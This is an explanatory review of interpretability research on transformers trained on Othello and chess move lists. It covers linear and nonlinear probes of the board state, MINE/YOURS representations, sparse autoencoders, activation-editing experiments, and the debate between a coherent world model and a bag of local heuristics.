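# Board-state world models and move-rule heuristics in transformers that play Othello and chess

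## The games, the networks and the question

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that only continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on move lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, yet nearly every move it ranks first is legal. Replaying a move list gives the exact position, so researchers can compare the activity inside the network with the true board, square by square, which is hardly ever possible with ordinary text.

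Researchers are interested in so small a network because of a dispute about language models in general. Some hold that training on next-item prediction yields only what Li and colleagues call surface statistics, a long list of correlations with no model of the process behind the sequence. Others think that such training can produce a *world model*, an internal representation of the state of that process which the network uses to produce its output. In Othello, the "world" is the board. Several groups have read the board out of Othello-GPT's activations and changed its moves by editing that representation. Others analyzed the same network and found a large collection of narrow rules, each concerned with a few squares. It is not obvious whether these findings conflict.

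### Othello

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8×8 board. At the start, black has discs on D4 and E5 and white has discs on D5 and E4, where the letter gives the column and the number gives the row. Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and outflanks at least one of the opponent's discs, which means that an unbroken line of them, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips every outflanked disc, in all directions. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

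A *legal-move pattern* consists of an empty square, a run of opposing discs starting next to it, and one of the player's own discs at the far end. A player can legally move to a square if it is the empty square in at least one such pattern. Much of the later research depends on this condition.

A game's first three moves can show the difficulty, because all three can flip the same disc. Black opens on C5, trapping the white disc on D5 between C5 and the black disc on E5, and D5 turns black. White plays C6 and flips D5 back along the diagonal that ends at E4. Black then plays D6 and flips D5 again, this time along the column that ends at D4.

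| Position | C5 | C6 | D4 | D5 | D6 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | black | white | empty | white | black |
| After black C5 | black | empty | black | **black** | empty | white | black |
| After white C6 | black | white | black | **white** | empty | white | black |
| After black D6 | black | white | black | **black** | black | white | black |

D5 changed colour with every move, although it does not appear in the list "C5, C6, D6". Its colour also affects which moves are legal. If white had answered C5 with C4 instead, that move would have flipped D4 and left D5 black, and D6 would have been illegal for black on the next turn. These dependencies get longer later in a game. The legality of move 40 may depend on a disc that was placed at move 6 and has changed colour several times since, and each of those flips depended on the colours of other discs.

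Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, contrast Othello with chess, where the move history shows fairly directly that a black knight stands on D4. In Othello, a black disc placed on E5 three moves ago may well be white by now. You can tell whether a square is occupied by checking whether it appears in the move list, but the disc's colour is harder to work out. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls legality a global property of the board for this sort of reason. Strictly, a move's legality depends only on the squares along the lines that run out from it, of which there are at most eight, but the colours on those lines can depend on almost anything that happened earlier.

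Othello move lists don't mark passes, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) note in *From States to Dynamics*, so when one player passes, two consecutive moves in the list belong to the other. Whether the number of moves is odd or even is therefore not a reliable guide to whose turn it is.

### The chess precedent

This use of a board game comes from work on chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on chess games in a notation that writes each move as two squares, so e2e4 moves the piece on e2 to e4. Each square is one *token*, the unit in which the network reads and predicts. To test whether the network tracks the board, one can give it the opening of a game and then only the starting square of the next move. Its next prediction is a destination for that piece. In one of their examples,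 f1 holds a bishop with five legal destinations. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network had failed to track which kind of piece is on f1, and a prediction of g2 would suggest that it had failed to track the piece already on g2.

After training on 200,000 games, the network's top prediction was a legal destination in 97.7% of 1,000 test positions, all of them more than 50 moves into a game. The figure was 92.9% with 50,000 training games and 74.0% with 15,000. With the largest training set, it fell to 91.9% when the prompt named a movable piece other than the one the players had moved. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a variant of the network on move lists with piece letters scattered through them, so that an N at the end of a list prompts the network for a knight's location. Its answers were always right for the type of piece that moved next and right 99.6% of the time for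 other types. Legal predictions also depended on distant moves. When the researchers let the network use only the last 50 tokens, the share of legal predictions fell from 97.7% to 95.8% with the largest training set and from 92.9% to 86.0% with the medium one.

This behavioural evidence suggests that the network tracks the pieces, but Toshniwal and colleagues did not look for a representation of the board inside it. Li and colleagues looked for one in a network that plays Othello. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

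### Othello-GPT

The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, where nobody ever plays. A4 is just word number 4 and H6 word number 58. Nothing in the input indicates that B4 and C4 are neighbours, or that there is a grid. The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and works with vectors of 512 numbers; Cao and colleagues put its size at 25.3 million parameters. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the next-move loss, which for each move is

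−log *p*(move actually played | moves before it).

Li and colleagues trained two versions. The *championship model* learned from human tournament games, 7,605 from one online source and 132,921 from another, of which they kept a fifth aside for validation. The *synthetic model* learned from 20 million computer-generated games of legal but otherwise random moves. The difference affects what each model has to gain from training. Good players prefer some legal moves to others, so the championship model can lower its loss by picking up strategy. In random play there is no strategy to pick up. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe the target as a uniform distribution: with *K* legal moves, each should get probability 1/*K* and every other square zero. (Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the end points of the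 game tree, which is not quite the same as choosing evenly among the legal moves at each turn. The later literature mostly treats it as if it were.)

### Inside a transformer, and how to look there

For each move in the list the network keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. It starts as a vector for the move's token, and every layer adds to it. Writing *x* for the stream on entering a layer, the layer computes

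*h* = *x* + attention(*x*, earlier positions), then *x*′ = *h* + MLP(*h*).

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions in the list. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at every position it can draw on. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 *MLP neurons*. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a function that keeps the output near zero unless the sum is high enough. If it is, the neuron fires and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fired. After the last layer, the network computes one score per square from weighted sums of the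 stream, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Beckmann and Queloz explain that an attention head in a given layer can use earlier positions in the move list only as they stand at that same depth. If the network completes its board for move 19 in layer 5, the early layers at move 20 cannot use the result. A person with a real board can update it after each move, but the network has to work out most of the board afresh each time, and it has 8 layers to deal with as many as 59 earlier moves.

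To find out what the streams contain, researchers train *probes*. A probe is a separate classifier that receives the network's activations and predicts something about the input, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. A linear probe just computes a weighted sum, **w**·**x** + *b*, for each option and picks the highest. Linear probes are especially informative because a neuron also begins with a weighted sum, so later neurons can directly use whatever a linear probe can extract. Cao and colleagues confirm that good linear probes get over 99% of squares right on Othello-GPT.

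A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also run *interventions*, in which they change activations in the middle of a computation and observe the effect on the output. If they alter the stream so that a probe's output for a square changes from a white disc to a black one, and the predicted moves change to those that are legal on the altered board, the representation has a causal role. Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy of Li's, in which a crow that has only ever heard two players calling out their moves begins to call out legal ones. On its perch lies a grid of two kinds of seed that matches the board. Finding the grid corresponds to probing, while rearranging the seeds and hearing the crow's next call change to match corresponds to intervening.

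An *ablation* is a cruder intervention that removes a component's output or replaces it with an average. Suppose a neuron seems to fire when a certain square is legal along a certain diagonal. Singh and colleagues reason that ablating it should lower the probability the model gives that square much more in those positions than in positions where the square is legal along a row.

### How well it plays

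Li and colleagues measured the top-1 error, which is how often the model's most probable move was illegal, over every step of games outside the training set. The error was 0.01% for the synthetic model, 5.17% for the championship model, and 93.29% for the same network before training.

The gap between the two trained models probably comes more from the amount of data than from human play being hard to learn. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language-model designs, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Error rates were below 0.1% for all seven after training on the full synthetic set, and between 3.3% and 13.7% on the full championship set. With only 200,000 synthetic games, still more than the championship set contains, error rates on synthetic games ranged from 13.6% to 45.0%, so human games were easier to learn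 from than an equal number of synthetic ones. Predicting two moves at once was harder for every model, with error rates of 2.8% to 6.2% even after training on the full synthetic set.

Top-1 error is also a lenient measure, because the network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones. Cao and colleagues had the synthetic model generate 1,000 whole games, sampling each move after the first from its predicted probabilities, and 885 were entirely legal. This implies an illegal-move rate of about 0.2% per turn, which is roughly twenty times the top-1 error but still very low for a network trained only on lists of square names.

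To test whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a new one on 20 million synthetic games, none of which opened with C5. Black has four possible opening moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4), so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The new network's error rate was 0.02%. Recall of whole sequences cannot explain this result, because stored transcripts would not help with games that begin with C5.

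The test rules out less than it may seem to. Li and colleagues concede in a footnote that different move orders can lead to the same board, as in the example above, where D6, C6, C5 produces the same position as C5, C6, D6. Training games with no C5 openings therefore still contain many of the positions that follow from one. Li and colleagues answer that the network receives only moves and never a board, so it could not have looked the position up. That is a fair reply to the worry about memorisation, but it doesn't settle how the network handles an unfamiliar list of moves. C5 still occurred in the training games as a later move, and so did every run of discs that passes through it. A network with a separate small rule for each such run would pass this test as easily as one with a single general procedure.

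### Two stages

Most people who work on Othello-GPT share a rough picture of what it does, which Singh and colleagues put as a two-step procedure: it updates a representation of the board, then uses that representation to predict legal moves. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for generating variants of the game, gives a formal version of the same division. A game there consists of a starting board *B*₀, an update rule *U* that takes a move and a board to the next board, and a validation rule *V* that takes a board to its set of legal moves:

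*B*ₜ = *U*(*m*ₜ, *B*ₜ₋₁), and the legal moves after *t* moves are *V*(*B*ₜ).

These equations describe the game, but a network might in principle compute the legal moves from the moves played so far without computing anything like *B*ₜ. Researchers use probes and interventions to find out whether it computes such an intermediate state.

If the network does have such a board, one hypothesis is that the board is a coherent model. It would represent one consistent position, the same whatever order of moves led to it, and the network would compute and use it by a compact general method. The rival hypothesis is that the network uses a *bag of heuristics*. A heuristic here is a local rule that looks at a small part of the input or the board and is often, but not always, right. The network would add up the outputs of many such rules, with no short procedure underlying them all. Reverse-engineering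 work from 2024, on which Singh and colleagues build, supported the heuristics hypothesis. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a similar shift in the evidence from outside the network, from early reports of coherent board features to later reports of a fragile world model, especially where different boards allow the same next moves.

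The hypothesis of local rules is two hypotheses, one about how the network gets from moves to the board and one about how it gets from the board to legal moves, and either can hold without the other. In the first stage, a local rule might be that if C6 was the last move, and D5 and E4 are occupied, then D5 now belongs to whoever played C6. This is correct in the worked example, but it fails when C6 was legal along some other line and the disc on E4 is the opponent's, so other rules would have to compensate. In the second stage, a local rule might be that if D6 is empty, D5 is the opponent's and D4 is one's own, then D6 is legal. That rule has no exceptions, and a full set of such rules, one for each legal-move pattern, would be the validation rule *V* written out as a list. Narrow rules in the second half of the network are therefore compatible with perfect play as long as the board is correct,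 but narrow rules in the first half could produce an incorrect board.

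## Reading the board out of the activations

To look for a board inside Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares, with black, white and empty as the possible answers. Its input is the residual stream **x** after a given layer, at the latest move in the list. The linear version computes

softmax(*W***x**),

where *W* is a table of 3 × 512 learned numbers, one row for each answer, and softmax turns the three weighted sums into probabilities. The two-layer version is itself a tiny neural network,

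softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂**x**)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *W*₂ computes a set of weighted sums, ReLU cuts each of them off at zero, and *W*₁ combines what is left. This lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can pick out.

A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time, because slightly more than half of the squares hold a disc on average over a whole game. (A footnote in the paper gives 47%, which looks like the accuracy of that guess rather than its error.) A more useful baseline is half of that error rate, about 26.5%, which is how often a probe would be wrong if it identified exactly which squares hold discs but picked their colours at random.

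Probes on an untrained network had similar error rates, 25.4% to 26.4% for the two-layer probe and 26.7% to 28.9% for the linear one, depending on the layer. Random weights evidently preserve some information about which squares have appeared in the move list, but almost none about colour.

On the trained synthetic model, the linear probes did only a little better, and their error never fell below 20.4%. The two-layer probes did much better, with error falling from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after layer 6. On the championship model, the lowest error rates were 23.6% for linear probes and 9.4% for two-layer probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

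### MINE and YOURS

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same synthetic model but labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move (MINE) or the opponent (YOURS), instead of by colour. On 1,000 games outside its training set, a linear probe using these labels got 99.6% of squares right after layer 6. With colour labels, their linear probes got about 75% right and their best two-layer probe 98.7%. Guessing the most common content of each square at each move number gets 61.8% right.

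Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same thing in an eight-layer network they trained themselves. The table gives error rates in percent and numbers the layers from 0 to 7, whereas both papers count from 1.

| After layer | Two-layer, colour labels, untrained network (Li and colleagues) | Linear, colour labels (Hazineh and colleagues) | Two-layer, colour labels (Li and colleagues) | Linear, MINE/YOURS labels (Hazineh and colleagues) |
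|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 | 24.3 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 24.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 24.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

A short calculation shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Suppose a square holds a disc and the residual stream carries two numbers along separate directions. The first, *m*, is +1 if the disc is MINE and −1 if it is YOURS. The second, *t*, is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with black as +1, is then the product *m* × *t*, because a disc is black if it is MINE on black's turn or YOURS on white's turn.

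A linear probe for colour can only compute *am* + *bt* + *d* for some fixed *a*, *b* and *d*. It needs a positive result in the two cases where the disc is black and a negative result in the two cases where it is white:

- black: *a* + *b* + *d* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0
- white: *a* − *b* + *d* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *d* < 0

Adding the two inequalities for black gives *d* > 0, and adding the two for white gives *d* < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from these two numbers, even though it has direct access to both. It can still detect which squares hold discs and use anything else that correlates with colour, which explains why the linear colour probes are only a few points below the coin-toss figure of 26.5%.

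A two-layer probe can compute a disc's colour from *m* and *t* with only two hidden units per square, because ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) equals 2 when the disc is black and 0 when it is white. The two-layer probes of 2022 very probably succeeded because they did this computation themselves. The table fits that explanation, since the linear MINE/YOURS probes have lower error at every layer than the two-layer colour probes, which must perform an extra operation.

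The relative labels also suit the game, because swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. A network that represents MINE and YOURS can use one set of legality rules for both players, while a network that represents black and white would need two. Nanda and colleagues admit that this looks obvious in hindsight, and they take it as a warning about probing, since black and white were natural categories for the researchers but not for the network. They also doubt that "linear" is a property of a network alone. A neuron that held the square of the distance between two objects could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity in a physics of inverse-square forces.

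Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which squares flip at each move, as well as the state of the board. Few squares flip on any one turn, so they scored the flip probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The score rose from 74.8% in the first column of their table to 97.1% after layer 5.

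### Passed turns

Nanda and colleagues set their labels by odd and even positions in the move list, and do not discuss passes. Hazineh and colleagues also use the length of the list to determine whose turn it is. If a player passes and the list does not record it, the labels are reversed, and the discs of the player whose turn it really is count as YOURS until a second pass restores the pattern.

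The effect on the overall score must be small. If the network tracks the real mover, every disc in a position with reversed labels counts as a probe error, although the network's board may be right. Passes mostly happen late, when discs fill most of the board, so with an overall error of 0.4%, such positions can make up at most about one in 200 of those tested. The network may instead use odd and even move numbers, as the labels do. The probe would then agree with the network, and the later layers would have to work out whose moves are legal. The published accuracies don't distinguish between these possibilities. Reversed labels may, however, account for part of the drop in probe accuracy that Nanda and colleagues report near the end of games.

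### From squares to whole boards

An accuracy of 99.6% per square sounds close to perfect, but a board has 64 squares. If errors were independent, the share of boards with every square right would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77,

so nearly a quarter of boards would contain a mistake. The result is very sensitive to the per-square figure. The two-layer probe's 1.7% error would give 33% perfect boards, and the 9.2% error after the first layer in the table would give about 0.2%.

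Errors are not independent, though, so the true share of perfect boards is almost certainly higher than 77%. At 99.6% accuracy, the average board has 64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26 wrong squares. If no board had more than one wrong square, 74% of boards would be perfect. That is the lowest share compatible with the accuracy, and it is only slightly below the independence estimate. The share rises as the errors cluster on fewer boards. If imperfect boards had three wrong squares on average, 91% of boards would be perfect.

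Errors are likely to cluster for several reasons. One move can flip a run of discs, so a network that incorrectly computes whether the run was outflanked will get all of those squares wrong. Errors also depend on a square's history. Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long they had held their current content, and found that two-layer probes of moderate size did best on contents that had stood for some time but not too long. Squares that had just changed were harder, and a move that flips four discs creates four such squares. Finally, accuracy varies over the game, so errors are concentrated on late boards, and early boards have few.

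Nanda and colleagues applied their probes after every layer and recorded the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were right. They published the results as a plot by move number, without an overall percentage, so the 77% can't be compared with a measured figure. The plot shows that the share of boards that are not fully right at any layer grows towards the end of the game. They offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. The network may not complete the board once it can find legal moves with less computation, or it may have learned a method that needs less computation because it has difficulty completing the board. Some of the wrong squares may also not affect which moves are legal.

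### Smaller networks

Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. In the smallest, with one layer and one head, the top-ranked move was still legal in 94.9% of 29,500 predictions. The figures for the other networks they list ranged from 98.6% to 99.9%. Probes after the first layer were about equally accurate in the networks with one, four and eight layers, and probes after deeper layers were more accurate.

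A probe on a one-layer network gets about 9% of the squares wrong, or about six per position, yet the network still plays a legal move about 19 times out of 20. Ranking a legal move first evidently requires much less than a correct board. It is also unclear how much of the probe's 91% accuracy depends on the network computing flips. The network could achieve part of it just by registering which player placed each disc, because many discs never flip, or flip back to their original colour. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation in a one-layer network, its moves did not follow the edit, while a network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one. High probe accuracy in a shallow network is therefore weak evidence that the network has a board in any useful sense.

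### Whether the probe computes the board itself

Nanda and colleagues describe a well-known objection to all probing results of this kind. A probe with enough capacity may compute or memorise a feature instead of extracting it from the activations. In the extreme case, a very large probe could recover the move list from the activations and replay the game. It would produce a perfect board for any network that keeps track of its input.

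The untrained network is the usual control. It receives the same moves, and its activations carry some information about them, yet a two-layer probe gets no further than occupancy plus a coin toss. Probes of that size evidently can't work out the flips from a scrambled record of the moves. (The control that Nanda and colleagues ran is less informative. Their linear probe on an untrained network was right only 34% to 37% of the time, which is worse than always answering "empty", so the probe itself had probably failed to learn.)

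The control cannot exclude the possibility that the trained network does most of the computation and leaves an easy last step to the probe. The two-layer colour probes very likely did such a step, multiplying by whose turn it is. The linear result is stronger evidence because a weighted sum cannot check whether C6 was just played *and* D5 was the opponent's *and* E4 is one's own. If a linear probe gives the right answer for D5 in nearly every position, the network must already have evaluated conditions like these.

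A linear probe can still add signals together, however. Suppose the network contained a few hundred separate signals, each registering one way D5 can change owner. The probe could learn to sum them to predict the contents of D5, even if no component of the network represented those contents directly. A later neuron could compute the same sum, so the information would be usable, but the "board" would be the total of many local rules. Probe accuracy therefore shows that the network has done the nonlinear part of the computation, but not whether it used a compact method or a bag of heuristics.

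### Evidence that does not start from labelled squares

Another worry is that researchers choose what to probe for. Yuan and Søgaard object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and reveal nothing about how the network as a whole arranges information. They tried to do without square labels by comparing networks of different designs. They fed the same games to two networks, took the activations *F*₁ and *F*₂ from the final layers, and looked for a linear map *W* that makes *WF*₁ as close as possible to *F*₂. In the supervised version, they fitted the map on matching positions from 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version, they withheld the matches. They trained a separate network to distinguish mapped vectors from genuine ones, trained the map to make the two harder to distinguish, and refined the result with a further fitting step.

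After alignment without supervision on synthetic games, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 across the seven pairs of networks the researchers tested. They also compared the vectors for different squares within a network. In the positions they illustrate, the square most similar to the predicted move was next to it on the board. They regard all this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

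The study makes it plausible that different designs learn similar things from Othello, but it adds little to the evidence that one of those things is the board. None of its comparisons tests whether a network represents what is on any square. Two networks with the same task can have similar final-layer activations because both encode the move number, the squares already played, or the moves they are about to predict, and the predicted moves probably dominate in a final layer. The aligned networks had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and between 27% and 38% of their top-ranked moves on synthetic games were illegal, so whatever they had in common was not an accurate board. It is also puzzling that for BART and Mistral on synthetic games, the unsupervised map scored 0.97 and the supervised one 0.79, although only the supervised map was fitted using known matching positions.

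*Sparse autoencoders* offer a better test. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *fᵢ*(**x**) **d***ᵢ*.

The **d***ᵢ* are fixed directions, called features, and the activations *fᵢ*(**x**) are zero for most features in any given position. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce **x** accurately with few active features, without being given a list of features to find. The result is difficult to judge in language models because nobody has a list of the right features, so Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the synthetic Othello model's activations after layer 6, and compared the features with 128 known facts, one for each square and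 disc colour. They used only positions just before a white move, to avoid the complication of relative labels.

They scored the autoencoders in two ways. For *coverage*, they found the feature with the highest F1 score for detecting each fact, then averaged those scores. For *board reconstruction*, they picked out every feature that is at least 95% precise for some fact, marked a fact as true whenever any of its features fired, and compared the resulting board with the real one. Empty squares do not count towards the reconstruction score.

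| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction score of 0.95 independently supports the probing results, since the autoencoders were trained without labels and fail almost completely on an untrained network. Karvonen and colleagues also found that features typically describe the position relative to the player whose turn it is, as MINE and YOURS do. The average best coverage score is only 0.52, which means that single features mostly do not correspond to single squares. Many features reliably indicate a fact about the board when they fire, but they fire in only some of the positions where that fact holds, as a feature for a particular configuration of several discs would.

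Karvonen and colleagues interpret the autoencoders' lower scores compared with the linear probe as a sign that autoencoders miss part of what the network represents. The probe's score of 0.99 shows that the information is in the activations. But the scores are also consistent with another explanation, that the network works in units closer to configurations of several discs, which the probe combines to recover the state of a single square.

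### Structure among the directions

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions, three for each square. The probe does not specify how the direction for "D5 is MINE" relates to those for "D5 is YOURS" or "E5 is MINE". On a real board these are related, because every square has the same three possible contents and the squares lie on a grid.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to use shared parts. It learns one vector **r***ₛ* for each square *s*, one vector **f***_c* for each possible content *c*, and a linear map that turns the residual stream into a matrix *B*. The score for content *c* on square *s* is

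**r***ₛ*ᵀ *B* **f***_c*.

The matrix *B* encodes the current position, and multiplying it by a square's vector and a content's vector tests whether that square has that content. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per content, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Using 52 numbers is a modest compression, since with 64 each square could have its own slot and the format would impose no constraint. The content vectors vary along two main axes, one separating empty squares from occupied ones and the other separating MINE from YOURS.

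To check that the saving comes from this structure and not just from redundancy, Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary linear probe with truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only the *k* most important directions. At *k* = 80 it had about as many parameters as the structured probe but reached only 85% accuracy, and it needed *k* = 120 to reach 99%. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because they trained the structured probe for accuracy in its compressed form but compressed the linear probe after training. The structured probe also uses up to 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions of the stream, which is closer to 120 than to 80.

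The square vectors partly reflect the board's layout. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board, and row and column distance together explain 54% of the variance in how similar two squares' vectors are. Some of this could come from the statistics of Othello positions, since adjacent discs often have the same owner, and Li and colleagues had already found a jumbled version of the board's grid in probes on an untrained network. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by adding up a random vector for each square and its content. The explained variance was 24% with real Othello positions and 3% with randomly coloured boards. The trained network therefore represents neighbouring squares more similarly than the positions alone would explain.

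This is some evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board with a spatial layout rather than as 64 unconnected labels. It is not evidence against local rules, because neurons that each read a short run of adjacent squares could plausibly produce the same geometry. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself builds its board from square and content vectors, and they leave the connection to its mechanisms to later work.

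Singh and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board in more than one place in the residual stream. They trained a linear probe for each square after layer 5, which was 99.4% accurate on 10,000 test games. A choice among three answers depends on only two differences between the probe's weight vectors, so they deleted those two directions from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe was 33% accurate, and they conclude that the linear representation is unique. The 33% is a little odd, since always answering "empty" should do better, and it may reflect how they averaged over the three answers or a probe that failed to train. Still, a second complete, linearly readable copy of the board would have kept accuracy near 99%. The test would not have detected a nonlinear copy.

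## Editing the board inside the network

A network can hold accurate information about the board without using it to choose a move. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a transformer of Othello-GPT's size on a version of Othello in which outflanked discs do not flip. Every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so each square can only hold one colour. A linear probe can recover the board without error, even from an untrained network, because it only has to detect which squares are occupied. But the network has no use for colour as separate information, and when the researchers edited a disc's colour in the activations, by any of three methods, the predicted moves barely changed.

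In standard Othello, by contrast, the same kinds of edit mostly produce the moves that are legal on the altered board.

### Following the probe's gradient

Each of Li and colleagues' tests consists of a partial game, a square, and new content for that square, such as a black disc on E6 in place of a white one. They run the network on the move list, stop partway, and apply their two-layer colour probe to the residual stream **x** at the latest move. The probe reports the current board *B*. They want it to report *B*′, which differs from *B* only on the chosen square, so they measure how far its output is from *B*′ with the cross-entropy loss *L* and change **x** in small steps that reduce this loss:

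**x**′ ← **x** − α ∂*L*(*p*(**x**), *B*′)/∂**x**.

Here *p* is the probe and α is the step size. The edit uses the same kind of gradient as probe training, but it updates the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed.

The next layer computes its output from the edited vector. Li and colleagues edit that output in the same way, and continue up to the last layer. They don't edit the streams at earlier moves. They got the best results by starting after layer 3, which makes five edits. They count layers from 1 in the text, so they call this layer 4. In an appendix, they give the next layer as the best start, with a somewhat higher error. They also tried a penalty for disturbing the other 63 squares, but it did not clearly help.

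An edit is scored by comparing the legal moves on the edited board with the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves. The error is the number of illegal moves among the network's *N* (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from them (false negatives). Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds two to the error.

On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the average error was 0.12 per board after the edit, compared with 2.68 when the unedited network was scored against the edited board. An error of 0.12 amounts to 60 wrong moves across the 1,000 boards, so the network's list of moves was exactly right on at least 94% of them. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average error from 2.59 to 0.06.

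The unreachable boards are meant to be the harder test. A network that had learned to associate familiar positions with their legal moves might do well on reachable boards, but its training games cannot have included any of the unreachable ones. The lower error on the unreachable boards makes that explanation very unlikely. Brodjian and colleagues confirmed the pattern on their own network. They flipped one disc on each of 1,000 boards and searched exhaustively for games leading to the resulting position. They found such games for 441 boards and ruled them out for 555. Edits worked about equally well on both groups.

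However, when an unreachable board is one disc away from a real one, the short runs of discs along its rows, columns and diagonals have all occurred in training games, just not together. Like the earlier test on games that open with C5, this test is therefore evidence against memorisation but not against the use of local rules.

### Adding one direction

The MINE/YOURS labels allow a much simpler edit. Instead of following a gradient, Nanda and colleagues add the linear probe's own weight vector for the content they want:

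**x**′ = **x** + α**w**_(s,c),

where *s* is the square, *c* is MINE, YOURS or EMPTY, and α sets the strength. They do this at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. The gradient method scored 0.12 and 0.11 on the same two tasks, so one addition per layer does at least as well as repeated optimisation.

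They ran a similar experiment with the direction for squares that have just flipped. Subtracting it for one such square reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. A disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who just moved, so it is always YOURS for the next player. The "flipped" and YOURS directions therefore probably overlap, and subtracting "flipped" may work partly by making the disc look less like YOURS. Because of this, the result doesn't establish that the network uses a record of recent flips to choose its move.

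*MetaOthello* describes networks trained on more than one variant of Othello. Directions from a probe trained on one variant's boards could be used to edit the network's board state in another variant almost as accurately as directions from that variant's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained another network of the same design on 5 million random games and found that adding vectors after a single layer could be enough to edit the board. In one example, the edit changed the colour of two discs at once. The moves that became illegal lost their probability, and the newly legal moves got about as much as the other legal moves. Placing a disc on a square nobody had played on also worked, although this never happens in the training games.

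One of Baldwin's failed edits is more informative than these successes. Flipping A1 from white to black should not have changed the legal moves, but the network gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal on the board Baldwin intended. The probe showed that B2 had flipped along with A1, because the directions for the two squares overlap. Baldwin leaves open whether the overlap is in the network's representation or only in the probe. The low probability was right for the board the probe reported after the edit, as one would expect if the network takes its moves from that board.

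### Latent saliency maps

Edits can also show which squares a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues pick a move and note its probability *p*₀. For each square *s*, they flip the network's representation of that square, note the move's new probability *pₛ*, and restore the original activations. The difference *p*₀ − *pₛ* is the saliency of *s* for that move. Colouring the 64 values onto a board gives a *latent saliency map*, called "latent" because it attributes the prediction to squares in the network's internal board rather than to moves in the input.

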